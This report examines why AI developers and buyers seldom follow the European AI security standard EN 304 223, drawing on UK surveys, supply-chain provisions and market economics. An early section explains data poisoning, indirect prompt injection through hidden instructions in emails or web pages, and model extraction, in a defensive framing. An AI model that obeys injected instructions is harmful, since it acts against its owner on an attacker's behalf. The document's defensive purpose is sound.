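# Why AI developers and their customers often do not use international AI security standards

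## What are international AI security standards, and what do they ask of developers?

International AI security standards are published documents that describe how organisations should protect AI models and systems from attack, theft and tampering. The main one is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published in December 2025. ETSI is a non-profit body with over 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries, and one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as makers of European standards. Anyone can download the standard for free, and following it is voluntary. Many developers do not follow it, and few of their customers ask them to.

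ETSI treats AI security as a part of cybersecurity, concerned with what an attacker can do to an AI system. Harm that arises without an attacker, such as a chatbot mistakenly giving wrong medical advice, belongs to AI safety. The two overlap, because an attacker who gains control of a chatbot can make it give wrong medical advice on purpose. Still, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the companion to the standard, excludes the misuse of AI from its scope and only notes which security measures might also reduce it.

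### Attacks that ordinary software does not face

AI developers face stolen passwords and unpatched servers, like other organizations. The case for a separate standard rests on attacks that exploit how models learn and take in text.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds malicious examples to a model's training data. A model's behaviour comes from this data rather than from lines of code that a programmer can read and correct, so anyone who can alter the data can change the behaviour without touching any code. Developers who train on public web pages are exposed to anyone who can edit those pages. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

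Indirect prompt injection is an attack on a finished model. A prompt is the input that directs a model's response. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types a harmful prompt into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document and waits for someone's AI system to process it, without ever logging in to that system. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's text in the same stream of words, and may act on both. If the system can send email or open files, an attacker whose instructions it follows can use it to do those things.

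An attacker can steal a model by copying its file of "weights", the numbers that training produces. Another method, called model extraction, is to send the model a large number of queries, record the answers and use them to build an approximate copy. Because each query looks like one from a paying customer, ETSI recommends limiting how many requests one user can make per minute and using software that flags sudden runs of repetitive queries.

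### Guidance, codes, specifications, standards and laws

Several kinds of document deal with these attacks, and they differ in who writes them and how much agreement lies behind them.

Guidance is advice, and any agency, company or charity can issue it. A code of practice is a more formal list of expectations, often from a government department. A technical specification comes from a standards body and contains technical requirements. According to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, the committee that drafts a specification also approves it, which makes the process quick. Europe's national standards organisations have to approve a European Standard (the "EN" in EN 304 223), and each then adopts it as a national standard.

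Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary. Under the World Trade Organization's definition, which ETSI quotes, compliance with a standard "is not mandatory". The EU can give a standard legal weight by linking it to a particular law, but EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

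### How EN 304 223 came about

The text has been through all of these stages except the last. It began as guidance in November 2023, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the guidelines into a draft code and asked for views on it between May and August 2024.

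According to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents to a government consultation endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. However, these respondents are hardly representative of the firms that would have to do the work. Respondents also wanted help with putting the code into practice, so DSIT commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. The UK government also made some changes to the draft, including a new principle on what to do with a model at the end of its life.

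DSIT published the finished code (the "UK AI code" in this report) on 31 January 2025 and took it to ETSI. ETSI's committee on securing AI issued it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and the companion guide in May. The national standards organisations had from 8 September to 8 December 2025 to consider the text as a European Standard, and ETSI adopted it on the last day. The national organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

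The UK AI code and EN 304 223 have the same 13 principles and the same number of provisions, and their wording is mostly identical. ETSI's definition of an end-user still refers to "the voluntary Code". A developer that had followed the UK AI code from the start would have had almost nothing to redo in December.

The British officials behind the standard wanted it to be useful to buyers as well as developers. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, which Hall wrote for DSIT during the vote, lists supplier requirements and procurement among the places where organisations could cite the standard.

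### Five phases, 13 principles, 72 provisions

The standard covers an AI system's lifecycle from design to disposal. ETSI divides this lifecycle into five phases and assigns each of the 13 principles to one of them. Each principle has numbered provisions, which are the actual instructions. There are 72 provisions, counting sub-provisions separately.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Containing "shall" |
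|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, designing for security, threats and risks, human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

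The last column matters because the verb in a provision determines whether it is required. DSIT defines "shall" as a requirement and "should" as a recommendation, and ETSI uses the words in the same way. In a voluntary standard, "shall" binds only organisations that want to claim they meet the standard. To make that claim, they must satisfy the 49 provisions that contain a "shall", but not the other 23.

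All models must go through security testing before release, but using independent testers is only a recommendation. Developers are also advised, but not required, to check whether a model's answers allow a user to reverse engineer its training data, and to treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. Under the monitoring principle, system operators must keep logs, but analysing them is only recommended.

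ETSI names five groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators deploy and run one. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of a system's data. End-users are employees and consumers. They have almost no duties, and ETSI mentions them mainly as people whom the other groups must inform. Affected entities are people and technologies that a system affects only indirectly. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a bank that builds a model for its own use is both a developer and a system operator.

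The UK AI code does not cover academics who build systems purely for research and do not intend to deploy them. DSIT says the code probably also excludes firms that resell models without developing or deploying them.

The mandatory provisions require a developer to train its staff in AI security, write down what a system is for and what could go wrong, and analyse threats. It must list its assets, including models and datasets and how they connect, and keep its development environment separate from its other environments. It also needs a public policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, tested plans for incidents and recovery, and a record of where public training data came from. After release it must supply security updates "where possible", and when it retires a model it must delete the data securely. A competent software firm already does much of this for its other products. The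 AI-specific work is mostly extending those practices to models, training data and prompts.

### Securing the supply chain, step by step

Principle 7, on the supply chain, is worth following in detail because few developers build everything themselves and all six of its provisions contain a "shall". In a running example from ETSI's guide, a mid-size software company takes an openly available classification model, trains it further on extra data and hosts the result as a service that detects fraudulent payments. The company is a developer because it adapted the model and a system operator because it runs it, so all six provisions apply to it.

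The first is to follow secure supply chain processes. Under the guide, the company takes components only from sources it has approved, and records the source, version, licence and history of each. For software libraries it keeps a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components. An SBOM does not cover models or datasets, and the equivalent for machine learning is still an "emerging field", so the company keeps its own records of these, including a model card (a short description of the model) and a checksum (a value computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file). It scans outside components for known flaws and fixes critical ones within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30 days. It also tests third-party models for serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in a saved model file so that it runs when the file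 is opened.

The standard covers this point in a single sentence and includes none of those details. The guide's measures are examples, and a firm may meet the provision in other ways.

Suppose the company then finds a model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any rival, but the model has no documentation and its maker cannot supply any. The company may still use the model, but the second provision requires it to justify the choice in writing. In the guide's example, it does so by recording how the model compared with the alternatives. The third provision requires the company to assess the risk and put controls in place. In the example, it scans the file, tests the model against deliberately misleading inputs, releases it first on low-risk cases and contracts former members of the team that made the model to help with testing. The fourth provision requires the company to share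 this paperwork with its users in an accessible form.

The fifth provision is to "re-run evaluations" on any released model the company intends to use, so the supplier's test scores are not enough. The company keeps a reusable set of tests for this and runs them again when outside circumstances change. In the guide's example, a new money-laundering law widens the definition of a suspicious transaction. Finally, the company has to tell users before it updates a model.

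The evidence of compliance is mostly documentation: inventories, checksums, scan results, a written justification, a risk assessment, test results and notices to users. A firm that adopts a risky model complies if it records its reasons and adds some sensible controls. This seems reasonable for a baseline, since banning poorly documented models outright would rule out many of the models developers use. But compliance gives customers better evidence that a supplier has considered a risk than of how much risk remains.

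Principle 2 of the standard requires ("shall") a developer or system operator that works with an outside provider to carry out due diligence on that provider, but only recommends ("should") ensuring that the provider follows EN 304 223. Principle 6 also recommends that those who rely on a cloud company have contracts that support compliance. An organisation can therefore meet every requirement in the standard without asking its suppliers whether they meet it.

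### The neighbouring documents, and which ones a firm can be certified to

EN 304 223 is one of several documents on AI security, and they differ in what proof of security a customer can get. Conformity assessment means checking that a product, organisation or process meets a set of requirements. The supplier, the buyer or an independent body can do the checking. Certification is the independent kind, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines as written assurance from an outside body that something meets specific requirements. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but leaves certification to separate companies.

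ISO/IEC 27001 is the established standard for information security, and organisations can be certified to it, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* explains. (The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner in this field.) The standard sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews an organisation uses to handle its security risks. These requirements are generic and apply to a law firm as much as to an AI laboratory.

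ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. ISO describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system. It covers security alongside ethics, transparency and the effects of AI on people. Organizations can also be certified to it, according to *ISO/IEC 42001* by BSI, the UK's national standards body. A certificate for either standard is evidence that an auditor found a working management process, but weaker evidence that a particular model would withstand poisoning or extraction.

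A newer ISO and IEC document, ISO/IEC 27090, deals with those attacks directly. It came out on 14 October 2026 after about four years of work, according to the Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). It covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with roughly a page of advice on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page from a specialist website. But it is guidance, and ISO does not allow certification to guidance. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a notice about another guidance standard, on sustainable purchasing, explains that an auditor needs clear, auditable requirements, and a guidance standard has only recommendations. It warns buyers that offers of certification against such a document "have no value".

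Two other organisations publish guidance that comes up often in this field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for handling AI risks, and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, maintains a "Top 10" list of the main weaknesses in applications built on large language models, as well as the AI Exchange, a larger catalogue of threats and controls. Developers tend to find these closer to their daily work than a formal standard, and ETSI lists the AI Exchange as a reference for ten of its 13 principles. These are all reference works, and developers cannot get a certificate for following them.

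EN 304 223 falls between the two groups. It has requirements, so a firm can check itself against them, and an outside body could in principle do the same. But outside bodies need an agreed method, so that two assessors looking at the same firm reach the same answer. ETSI's guide does not cover how to verify conformity. Another specification, TS 104 216, is meant to do that, and EN 304 223 already cites it. However, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), from the UK technology trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 in January as still in development.

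Assessment is also difficult because a model can change afterwards. Later the same month, ETSI (2026) published a general method for assessing AI systems continuously, because audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that developers keep retraining. When EN 304 223 appeared, a customer who wanted an outside certificate could ask a supplier for ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001, but neither involves a check against ETSI's 72 provisions.

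## How many organisations know these standards, and how many use them?

EN 304 223 came out without a certificate, so there was no list of certified firms to count. Estimates of how many organisations follow the standard have to rely on surveys, and the UK government has paid for three relevant ones. Most of the firms surveyed that sell AI security services have heard of the standard. The surveys give no comparable figure for AI developers, who are supposed to follow it, and the evidence for businesses that buy AI is indirect.

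AI security providers, AI developers and AI buyers are easy to confuse. A security provider sells services such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and, unlike a developer, does not have to build any AI. A buyer may be a dental practice with a ChatGPT subscription.

A respondent's "yes" can also mean different things. Someone can have heard of EN 304 223 without opening it, or have read it without changing anything at work. A firm that uses the standard may apply only the parts that suit it. Establishing whether the firm meets all 49 mandatory provisions would require an assessment, by the firm itself or by an outsider.

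The three surveys give few direct figures on the UK AI code and EN 304 223.

| | AI security providers | AI developers | Businesses that buy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of it | 92% (UK AI code), 86% (EN 304 223) | No figure | No figure |
| Know it in detail | 48% (UK AI code), 45% (EN 304 223) | No figure | No figure |
| Refer to it when creating or selling services | 50% (UK AI code), 48% (EN 304 223) | No figure | No figure |
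| Passed an assessment against it | No figure | No figure | No figure |

### Firms that sell AI security

The figures in the table come from DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (July 2026). Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 200 providers of software security and 50 providers of AI security between 26 November 2025 and 30 January 2026, mostly by telephone. Most respondents were directors or other senior staff. The AI security sample is small, but another government study had found only 111 such providers in the UK. Of the 50 surveyed, 15 had at least 250 staff and 16 had fewer than ten.

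Nearly all of these firms had heard of the documents, but just under half said they knew them in detail. About the same share said they refer to the documents when creating or selling services. When dealing with clients, only 14%, or about seven firms, said they refer to EN 304 223, and 16% said they refer to the UK AI code.

The survey's timing is one reason to be cautious about the 48%. Pye Tait began the survey on 26 November, and ETSI did not adopt EN 304 223 until 8 December. A firm that answered in the first twelve days could not have been using the adopted standard, and one that answered on the last day had had less than eight weeks to read it and apply it to its services. Many respondents probably had in mind the UK AI code or the technical specification that ETSI issued in April 2025. The texts are nearly identical, so this makes little difference to what the firms know, but the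 48% is better read as a figure for all these documents together than for the European Standard alone.

DSIT also describes the answers about use as unprompted, because the question came before any discussion of the code or the standard. That would mean about half of the sample named a new standard from memory, which is hard to believe when only five firms named the widely used OWASP guidance, answers that DSIT files under "other". Some respondents answered online and may have ticked boxes on a list that included the standard but not OWASP. If so, the 48% partly measures how many respondents recognised the standard when they saw it listed.

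How firms were recruited probably matters more. Pye Tait tried to reach every provider it could find, 127 in all, and participation was voluntary. DSIT advertised the survey in its cyber security newsletter, sent industry bodies a letter of endorsement signed by a senior official, and drew on its own network. Firms that read a DSIT newsletter are more likely than others to answer a DSIT survey and to have heard of a DSIT code. This fits what firms said about where they first heard of the documents. Of those aware of the UK AI code, 56% named DSIT and 53% named the NCSC (they could give more than one answer). For EN 304 223, the shares were 41% and 44%. DSIT concedes that firms may give flattering answers when a survey is for the government, though it has no direct evidence that they did.

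The percentages are rough. Even a random sample of 50 of the 111 known providers would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way for the 45% with detailed knowledge of the standard. The 50 firms were not chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A firm can also truthfully report that it uses a standard without having changed how it works. Pye Tait asked the providers who knew the documents how much they expected them to influence their services, from 1 (none) to 10 (high). The average among AI security providers was 6.1 and the most common answer was 5. Many of those who expected a strong influence said the code matched what they already did.

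### Why these firms cannot stand for developers

Even if the figures were exact, they would describe security providers rather than the AI developers and customers this report is about. Security providers have an incentive that developers lack to read a standard early and know it well, because they could sell services that help developers meet each of its principles.

The software half of the same research gives some idea of how large the difference can be. The Software Security Code of Practice, which DSIT and the NCSC developed, is a voluntary sister document to the UK AI code and came out in May 2025. Pye Tait found that 81% of software security providers had heard of it, compared with 22% of UK businesses in a separate government survey from about the same time. Most of those businesses do not write software, so they represent developers no better than the security firms do. Awareness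 among software developers presumably falls somewhere between the two figures, which is a very wide range.

DSIT also reports that the services on sale cover the principles of the standard well. 78% of AI security providers said a primary aim of at least one of their services is to help customers evaluate threats and manage risks to an AI system, and 77% said a primary aim is to help with testing. The main gap is disposal of data and models, for which 27% of providers offer nothing. These figures describe the services developers could buy. Pye Tait did not ask developers whether they had bought any, so the figures don't show how many have.

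After noting the strong awareness in the security market, DSIT recommends directing awareness campaigns, incentives or enforcement at "technology producers and their customers". This suggests that it doesn't think the 86% figure applies to those groups.

### Businesses that buy AI

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has a much stronger sample, though of a different population. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 UK businesses, chosen at random, and weighted the results to match the country's businesses by size, sector and region. The survey left out sole traders, public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, and businesses with no IT. The margin of error for the full business sample is at most 2.6 percentage points. About 81% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten, so the survey's figures for "businesses"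 mostly describe very small firms.

Of these businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering doing so. Another 45% said AI was not relevant to them. Adoption was higher among larger firms, at 39% of those with 50 to 249 staff and 45% of those with 250 or more.

Ipsos then asked the 31% whether they had specific cyber security practices for AI, and 24% of them said yes, or about 7% of all UK businesses. Another 31% of this group had no such practices and no plans for any. A further 38% chose the answer "No – but we may implement these in the next 12 months", according to the questionnaire that DSIT published alongside the results. DSIT's account describes these firms as planning to introduce practices within a year, which is a stronger commitment than the answer they chose.

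The question was also broad. It was about practices "to manage the risks from the use of AI technology", so a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot would count. The measures in EN 304 223 for organisations that run an AI system go further, and include logs and tested incident plans. The share of businesses that do those things for their AI systems is presumably well below 24%.

The survey does not show whether buyers have heard of the UK AI code, because Ipsos did not ask. It read half of the businesses a list of government schemes and asked which ones they knew. For this edition DSIT added two codes of practice to the list, one on cyber governance from April 2025 and the one on software security from May 2025, but not the UK AI code, which is older than both. The list could hardly have included EN 304 223, since ETSI adopted it in the last month of the survey. The question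 about certificates covered ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme for basic IT security, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

The nearest substitute is the 22% of businesses that recognised the Software Security Code, and even that is probably too high. Cyber Essentials has been in the survey for about a decade, and only 17% of businesses recognised it. It would be surprising if a voluntary code had overtaken it within months. The breakdown by size makes it more so:

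| Staff | Recognised the Software Security Code | Recognised Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 21% | 14% |
| 10–49 | 23% | 25% |
| 50–249 | 29% | 56% |
| 250 or more | 51% | 64% |

Medium and large firms, which are more likely to have someone in charge of IT, knew the older scheme much better than the new code. Only the smallest firms recognised the new code more often, probably because some of them said yes to a name that sounded plausible. "AI Security Code of Practice" sounds plausible too, so if Ipsos adds it to the list, the first result will probably also overstate awareness.

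Cyber Essentials also shows that businesses can do roughly what a scheme requires without having heard of it. Only 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme and 5% said they held the certificate, but 24% reported technical controls in all five of the areas it covers. Similarly, an AI developer might meet a good part of EN 304 223 without having heard of it, and a survey about awareness would not show this.

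Even businesses that know of the government's advice often do not act on it. Of those that recognised at least one of its campaigns or guides, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier.

### How word reaches buyers

Few businesses get their security advice from the bodies that wrote the UK AI code. When Ipsos asked businesses where they had looked for information on cyber threats in the past year, mostly without offering a list of answers, 1% named the NCSC and 4% named any government or public source, according to DSIT. The most common answer by far was an outside security or IT consultant, at 27% overall and 51% among firms with 50 to 249 staff. In follow-up interviews, small businesses talked about leaving decisions to their IT provider.

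So if buyers hear about EN 304 223, it will probably be from a consultant. Pye Tait found that 86% of the AI security providers had heard of the standard, but only 14% referred to it with clients. Ordinary businesses may hear about it even less often than this suggests, because they usually call a general IT firm, not one of the country's 111 AI security providers. The government has done well at informing specialists, but there is little sign so far that they are telling their clients.

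### The 2024 survey, and a decline that probably did not happen

The research company IFF interviewed 350 UK businesses for an earlier survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024). The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the government had published a draft of the UK AI code. Of the 239 businesses that were using AI, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for it, 40% had some and 13% did not know.

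IFF also asked what the practices were. Of the 150 firms that had or intended to have them, 27% mentioned "firewalls for AI", 19% said they made sure personal data did not go to third parties, and 29% could not say. None of the answers IFF listed involved testing a model or checking where its training data came from. These answers are a good reason not to treat a yes to this kind of question as evidence that a firm is protecting its models.

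The firms without practices, or without plans for any, gave various reasons. Some 14% had not thought about it or did not know enough, and another 14% did not use AI for anything sensitive. Others thought AI was not yet used widely enough to need special measures (11%) or that their general security covered it (10%). Lack of knowledge was not the dominant reason, but these figures may understate it, because people are not very good at reporting what they have never heard of.

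In early 2024, 40% of firms using AI had practices for it, compared with 24% of firms in the later survey, in late 2025. The difference may overstate any decline because the two figures cover different sets of firms. IFF's 40% covers only firms already using AI, while Ipsos's 24% also includes firms that were still adopting it or only considering it. Firms that have not bought any AI yet have little reason to have rules for it. If all the firms with practices in the Ipsos survey were already using AI, the share among current users would be about 35%, which would close two thirds of the gap.

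The samples differ even more. IFF set out to interview 50 firms in each of seven industry groups, chosen because AI was likely to be common there or because an attack could do serious damage to society. It deliberately included more medium and large firms than a random sample would have. According to DSIT's technical report, interviewers ended the call if a firm neither used AI nor planned to. Only 3% of the businesses they called completed an interview. IFF did not weight the results because, with so few interviews, the weights would have been too large. It warned that the figures do not represent businesses in general.

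The firms in IFF's sample were unusually careful about security. Of these firms, 29% adhered to Cyber Essentials, compared with 5% in the 2023 Breaches Survey, and 59% had carried out a cyber risk assessment, compared with 29% in the Breaches Survey. Among IFF's smallest firms, those with fewer than ten staff, 31% had AI-specific practices, which is closer to the later figure.

Finally, the questions differed. IFF asked about practices "explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy" and recorded yes, no or don't know. Ipsos asked about managing risks from the use of AI, and also let firms say they might do something next year, a softer answer than no. The two surveys cannot show whether practice has improved or got worse since 2024.

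### The missing developers

Only one result in the three surveys comes close to describing developers. DSIT reports, in one sentence on the IFF survey, that businesses that developed their AI in-house were neither more nor less likely than others to have specific security practices for it. This would be worrying if it held for developers generally, since one would expect people who build models to know more about how to attack them. But only about 20 of the 94 businesses using machine learning had built it themselves, so IFF could have missed quite a large difference. Many of these were presumably firms such as manufacturers and insurers that built a tool for their own use, rather than companies that sell AI.

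The Breaches Survey cannot fill the gap because it does not separate AI developers from businesses that only buy AI tools. Ipsos told respondents to count both tools they were developing and tools they had bought off the shelf, and recorded the two together. The sample probably included few developers anyway, since only 81 of the 2,112 businesses were in information and communication, the sector most likely to include them.

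A survey of developers should be feasible. DSIT cites a government analysis which found that the number of AI companies in the UK grew by more than 85% between 2022 and 2024, so a list of them must exist. Pye Tait reached 50 firms in a market of about 111, and AI developers should be no harder to find. Until someone does such a survey, we can only guess whether developers ignore the standard because they have not heard of it or because they have decided not to use it.

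The evidence is also almost entirely British. Seven of Pye Tait's 50 AI security providers had their headquarters in the US or elsewhere in Western Europe, but all seven also operated in the UK. Respondents mostly learned of the documents from two British government bodies. A security firm in Spain or Poland would not normally be on DSIT's mailing list, so awareness there may well be lower, but none of these surveys can confirm it.

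### Counting certificates instead

None of the three surveys counted the firms that meet EN 304 223. One alternative is to count certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, since certification at least involves an outside auditor. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a Spanish-language summary of certificate numbers, covers 16 standards. It lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001, which was then about a year old.

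Even an accurate count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would not show how many AI developers hold one, because organisations that only provide or use AI systems can also be certified. ISO (2025) set out this scope in ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for the bodies that audit organisations against the standard, published in July 2025. Organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems now make up a large part of the economy. KPMG Canada (2026), an accounting and advisory firm, announced in August 2026 that it had obtained the certificate. The partner who leads its AI work said the process had given the firm insights to share with clients "who are facing the same questions".

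## Why do customers rarely ask AI suppliers to comply?

Many businesses that use AI don't ask suppliers to comply because they have no particular security requirement in mind. In the early 2024 survey that IFF ran for DSIT, interviewers asked 350 UK businesses whether they expected AI companies to build any specific security requirements or features into their products. Thirty-nine percent said no, and another 33% were unsure. Among firms with fewer than ten staff, 47% said no.

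Firms that did expect something mostly gave vague answers. The most common was data protection and privacy, at 11% overall and 23% among large firms. Only 3% mentioned better security in general, and 2% mentioned protection against hacking. Another 2% wanted data sources to be legal and reliable, the only listed answer close to anything in EN 304 223 that applies specifically to AI developers. IFF had asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber security, so other staff would probably not have given better answers.

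These answers are nearly three years old and predate the UK AI code. IFF's firms were more careful about security than most, so UK businesses in general probably expected even less from AI suppliers at the time. Expectations may have risen since 2024, but the Breaches Survey of late 2025 did not cover them.

### What businesses check before they buy

DSIT's Breaches Survey has newer figures, which cover suppliers of every kind. It found that 15% of UK businesses formally review the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers, and that large firms are four times as likely to do this as the smallest.

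| Staff | Review immediate suppliers | Review wider supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 12% | 5% |
| 10–49 | 22% | 10% |
| 50–249 | 30% | 13% |
| 250 or more | 48% | 24% |
| All businesses | 15% | 6% |

The last column matters for AI because a company that sells a chatbot often builds it on another company's model, so a customer that reviews only the chatbot company has not checked the model's developer.

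Only 11% of businesses require their suppliers to hold any certificate or accreditation. Among large firms, the share rose from 21% to 41% in a year, and the share that require Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26%. The sample had only 155 large firms, so the size of the increases is uncertain, but DSIT reports both as statistically significant.

Large customers do ask suppliers for security certificates, but only for ones that exist. One large property company told Ipsos that it now insists on Cyber Essentials Plus for new suppliers because trained auditors test the supplier's systems. When EN 304 223 came out, it had no equivalent certificate that such a customer could ask for. Customer requests can influence suppliers. A small IT firm said it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it".

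Ipsos also asked how much security matters when businesses buy new software, probably the survey's closest question to buying AI. Security mattered to a large extent for 22% of businesses (69% of large ones) and to some extent for another 20%. The most common answer, given by 38%, was that security was not a major concern and that they bought from established companies. Another 12% did not consider security at all.

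### What security firms say about their clients

Firms that sell AI security report moderate interest from their clients. Pye Tait asked them to score the interest of current and potential clients over the previous six to 12 months on a scale of 1 to 10. DSIT reports averages ranging from 6.2, for deployment, maintenance and end of life, to 7.2, for secure development. Clients of specialist security firms probably care more about AI security than most customers do.

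The most common reasons providers gave for scores of five or below were that security was not a priority for the client, that clients underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach, and that clients thought their present measures were enough. DSIT warns that the samples are small. Between 37 and 47 firms scored each theme, and only the low scorers gave reasons, so probably only a handful of firms gave each one. These firms also make more money when clients are more worried about security.

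Clients may be right that a breach would cost them little. In the Breaches Survey, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, and DSIT puts the cost of the most disruptive one at £0 at the median and £4,000 at the 95th percentile. An owner with that experience could reasonably decide not to pay much extra for security. However, most of these incidents were phishing, and the costs are the firms' own estimates, so the figures are weak evidence about the damage an attacker could do with an AI system that can open customer files and send email.

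Weak customer demand affects what security firms sell. According to DSIT, 71% of AI security providers said that substantially more client demand would encourage them to offer more services, and 51% said the same of legislation. But among software security providers, 33% cited client demand and 55% cited legislation.

### Why a buyer does not pay for security it cannot see

The economist George Akerlof modeled markets in which buyers cannot judge quality, with used cars as the example. In 2001, *Why Information Security is Hard*, by the security researcher Ross Anderson, applied this model to security products. Suppose 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are on offer. Once buyers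 notice, the price drops to $1,000.

In an invented example, two AI suppliers each sell a customer service chatbot that they describe as secure. Supplier A tests its model and checks its training data, which adds £2,000 a year to its price. Supplier B does neither. A serious breach would cost the customer £50,000.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price | £12,000 | £10,000 |
| Yearly chance of a serious breach | 2% | 10% |
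| Expected loss | £1,000 | £5,000 |
| Price plus expected loss | £13,000 | £15,000 |

A customer who could see all of this would choose A and be £2,000 a year better off. A customer who knows that one of the products is secure, but not which, expects to lose £3,000 with either, the average of £1,000 and £5,000, and so buys the cheaper one. A's supplier then has to absorb the £2,000 or stop doing the security work. If it stops, even customers willing to pay for the secure version can no longer buy it.

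The customer could pay someone to check which product is secure. But it thinks there is an even chance that the cheaper product is secure, in which case the check would not change what it buys, so it should pay at most £1,000. For a dental practice with a contract and possible losses one-twentieth the size, the limit is £50. A check takes about as much work for a small customer as for a large one, so we should expect small firms to check their suppliers less often, even if they care about security just as much.

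One objection to the model is that sellers may not know how secure their products are either. The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) makes this argument against Anderson and calls the result a market for silver bullets, an idea that the essay *The Market for Silver Bullets* sets out at length. The post cites Forrester research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

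This is partly true of AI. A developer may not know that someone has poisoned its training data, but it does know whether it tested the model and whether it recorded where the data came from. EN 304 223 mostly covers this kind of work, so a developer could truthfully answer most of a customer's questions without knowing how secure the product is.

A case from the Breaches Survey is harder to fit into the model, because the buyer knew about the product's weakness. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm told Ipsos that the firm's new software for managing customer records did not support multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password). The interviewee had pointed this out during the rollout, but "it still didn't stop us adopting it". Standards and certificates can show customers which product is more secure, but they do not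 make them value security above price or features.

The person who chooses a product may also have different interests from the firm's. Anderson notes that managers often knowingly buy second-rate products from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. Some of the 38% who rely on established companies may do so for this reason. For a small firm, though, a well-known name may just be the easiest evidence to get.

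### What Danish software firms hear from their customers

The best evidence on what customers ask for comes from Denmark and concerns ordinary business software. For *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people from 15 small and medium-sized software firms between November 2023 and January 2024, then tested their findings in a workshop with six of them. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and did not interview any customers, so the findings reflect only the suppliers' accounts.

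Large customers asked for audit reports, penetration test results or certificates such as ISO/IEC 27001, and some put specific measures such as encryption into the contract. Many sent questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions. Small customers asked for little or nothing, and the suppliers attributed this to limited knowledge and a lack of technical staff and money. One interviewee said that small organisations assume a product is secure if it uses Microsoft's services.

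The suppliers used five methods to show that they were secure:

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | One certificate can satisfy many customers | Expensive for a small firm |
| Test and audit reports | An outsider may have done the checking | Costly, and soon out of date |
| Questionnaires | Can replace a missing certificate | Long, repetitive and often irrelevant |
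| Meetings where the supplier opens its systems and code | The customer can ask about its own concerns | Only as good as the people in the room |
| Reputation and references | Easy for a non-expert to understand | Subjective |

Customers do not always understand the detailed requests they send. When one supplier asked what some of the questions in customers' questionnaires meant, customers admitted more than once that "we don't even know what we're asking". The supplier suspected that they were sending the questions only because some standard told them to. Another supplier said that its customers stopped asking once they saw an audit report from PwC, a large accounting firm.

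Some customers did not insist on certification. One supplier had worked through ISO/IEC 27001 but thought certification too expensive, and said that customers were happy with the documents it could show them. Another said that financial institutions wanted its processes documented according to the same standard, though not necessarily certified. Customers like these might also accept a documented self-assessment against EN 304 223. Others were stricter. One liked a supplier's product but could not buy it without a report under SOC 2, an audit framework for companies that store customer data in the cloud, or something similar.

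### What a request for compliance has to contain

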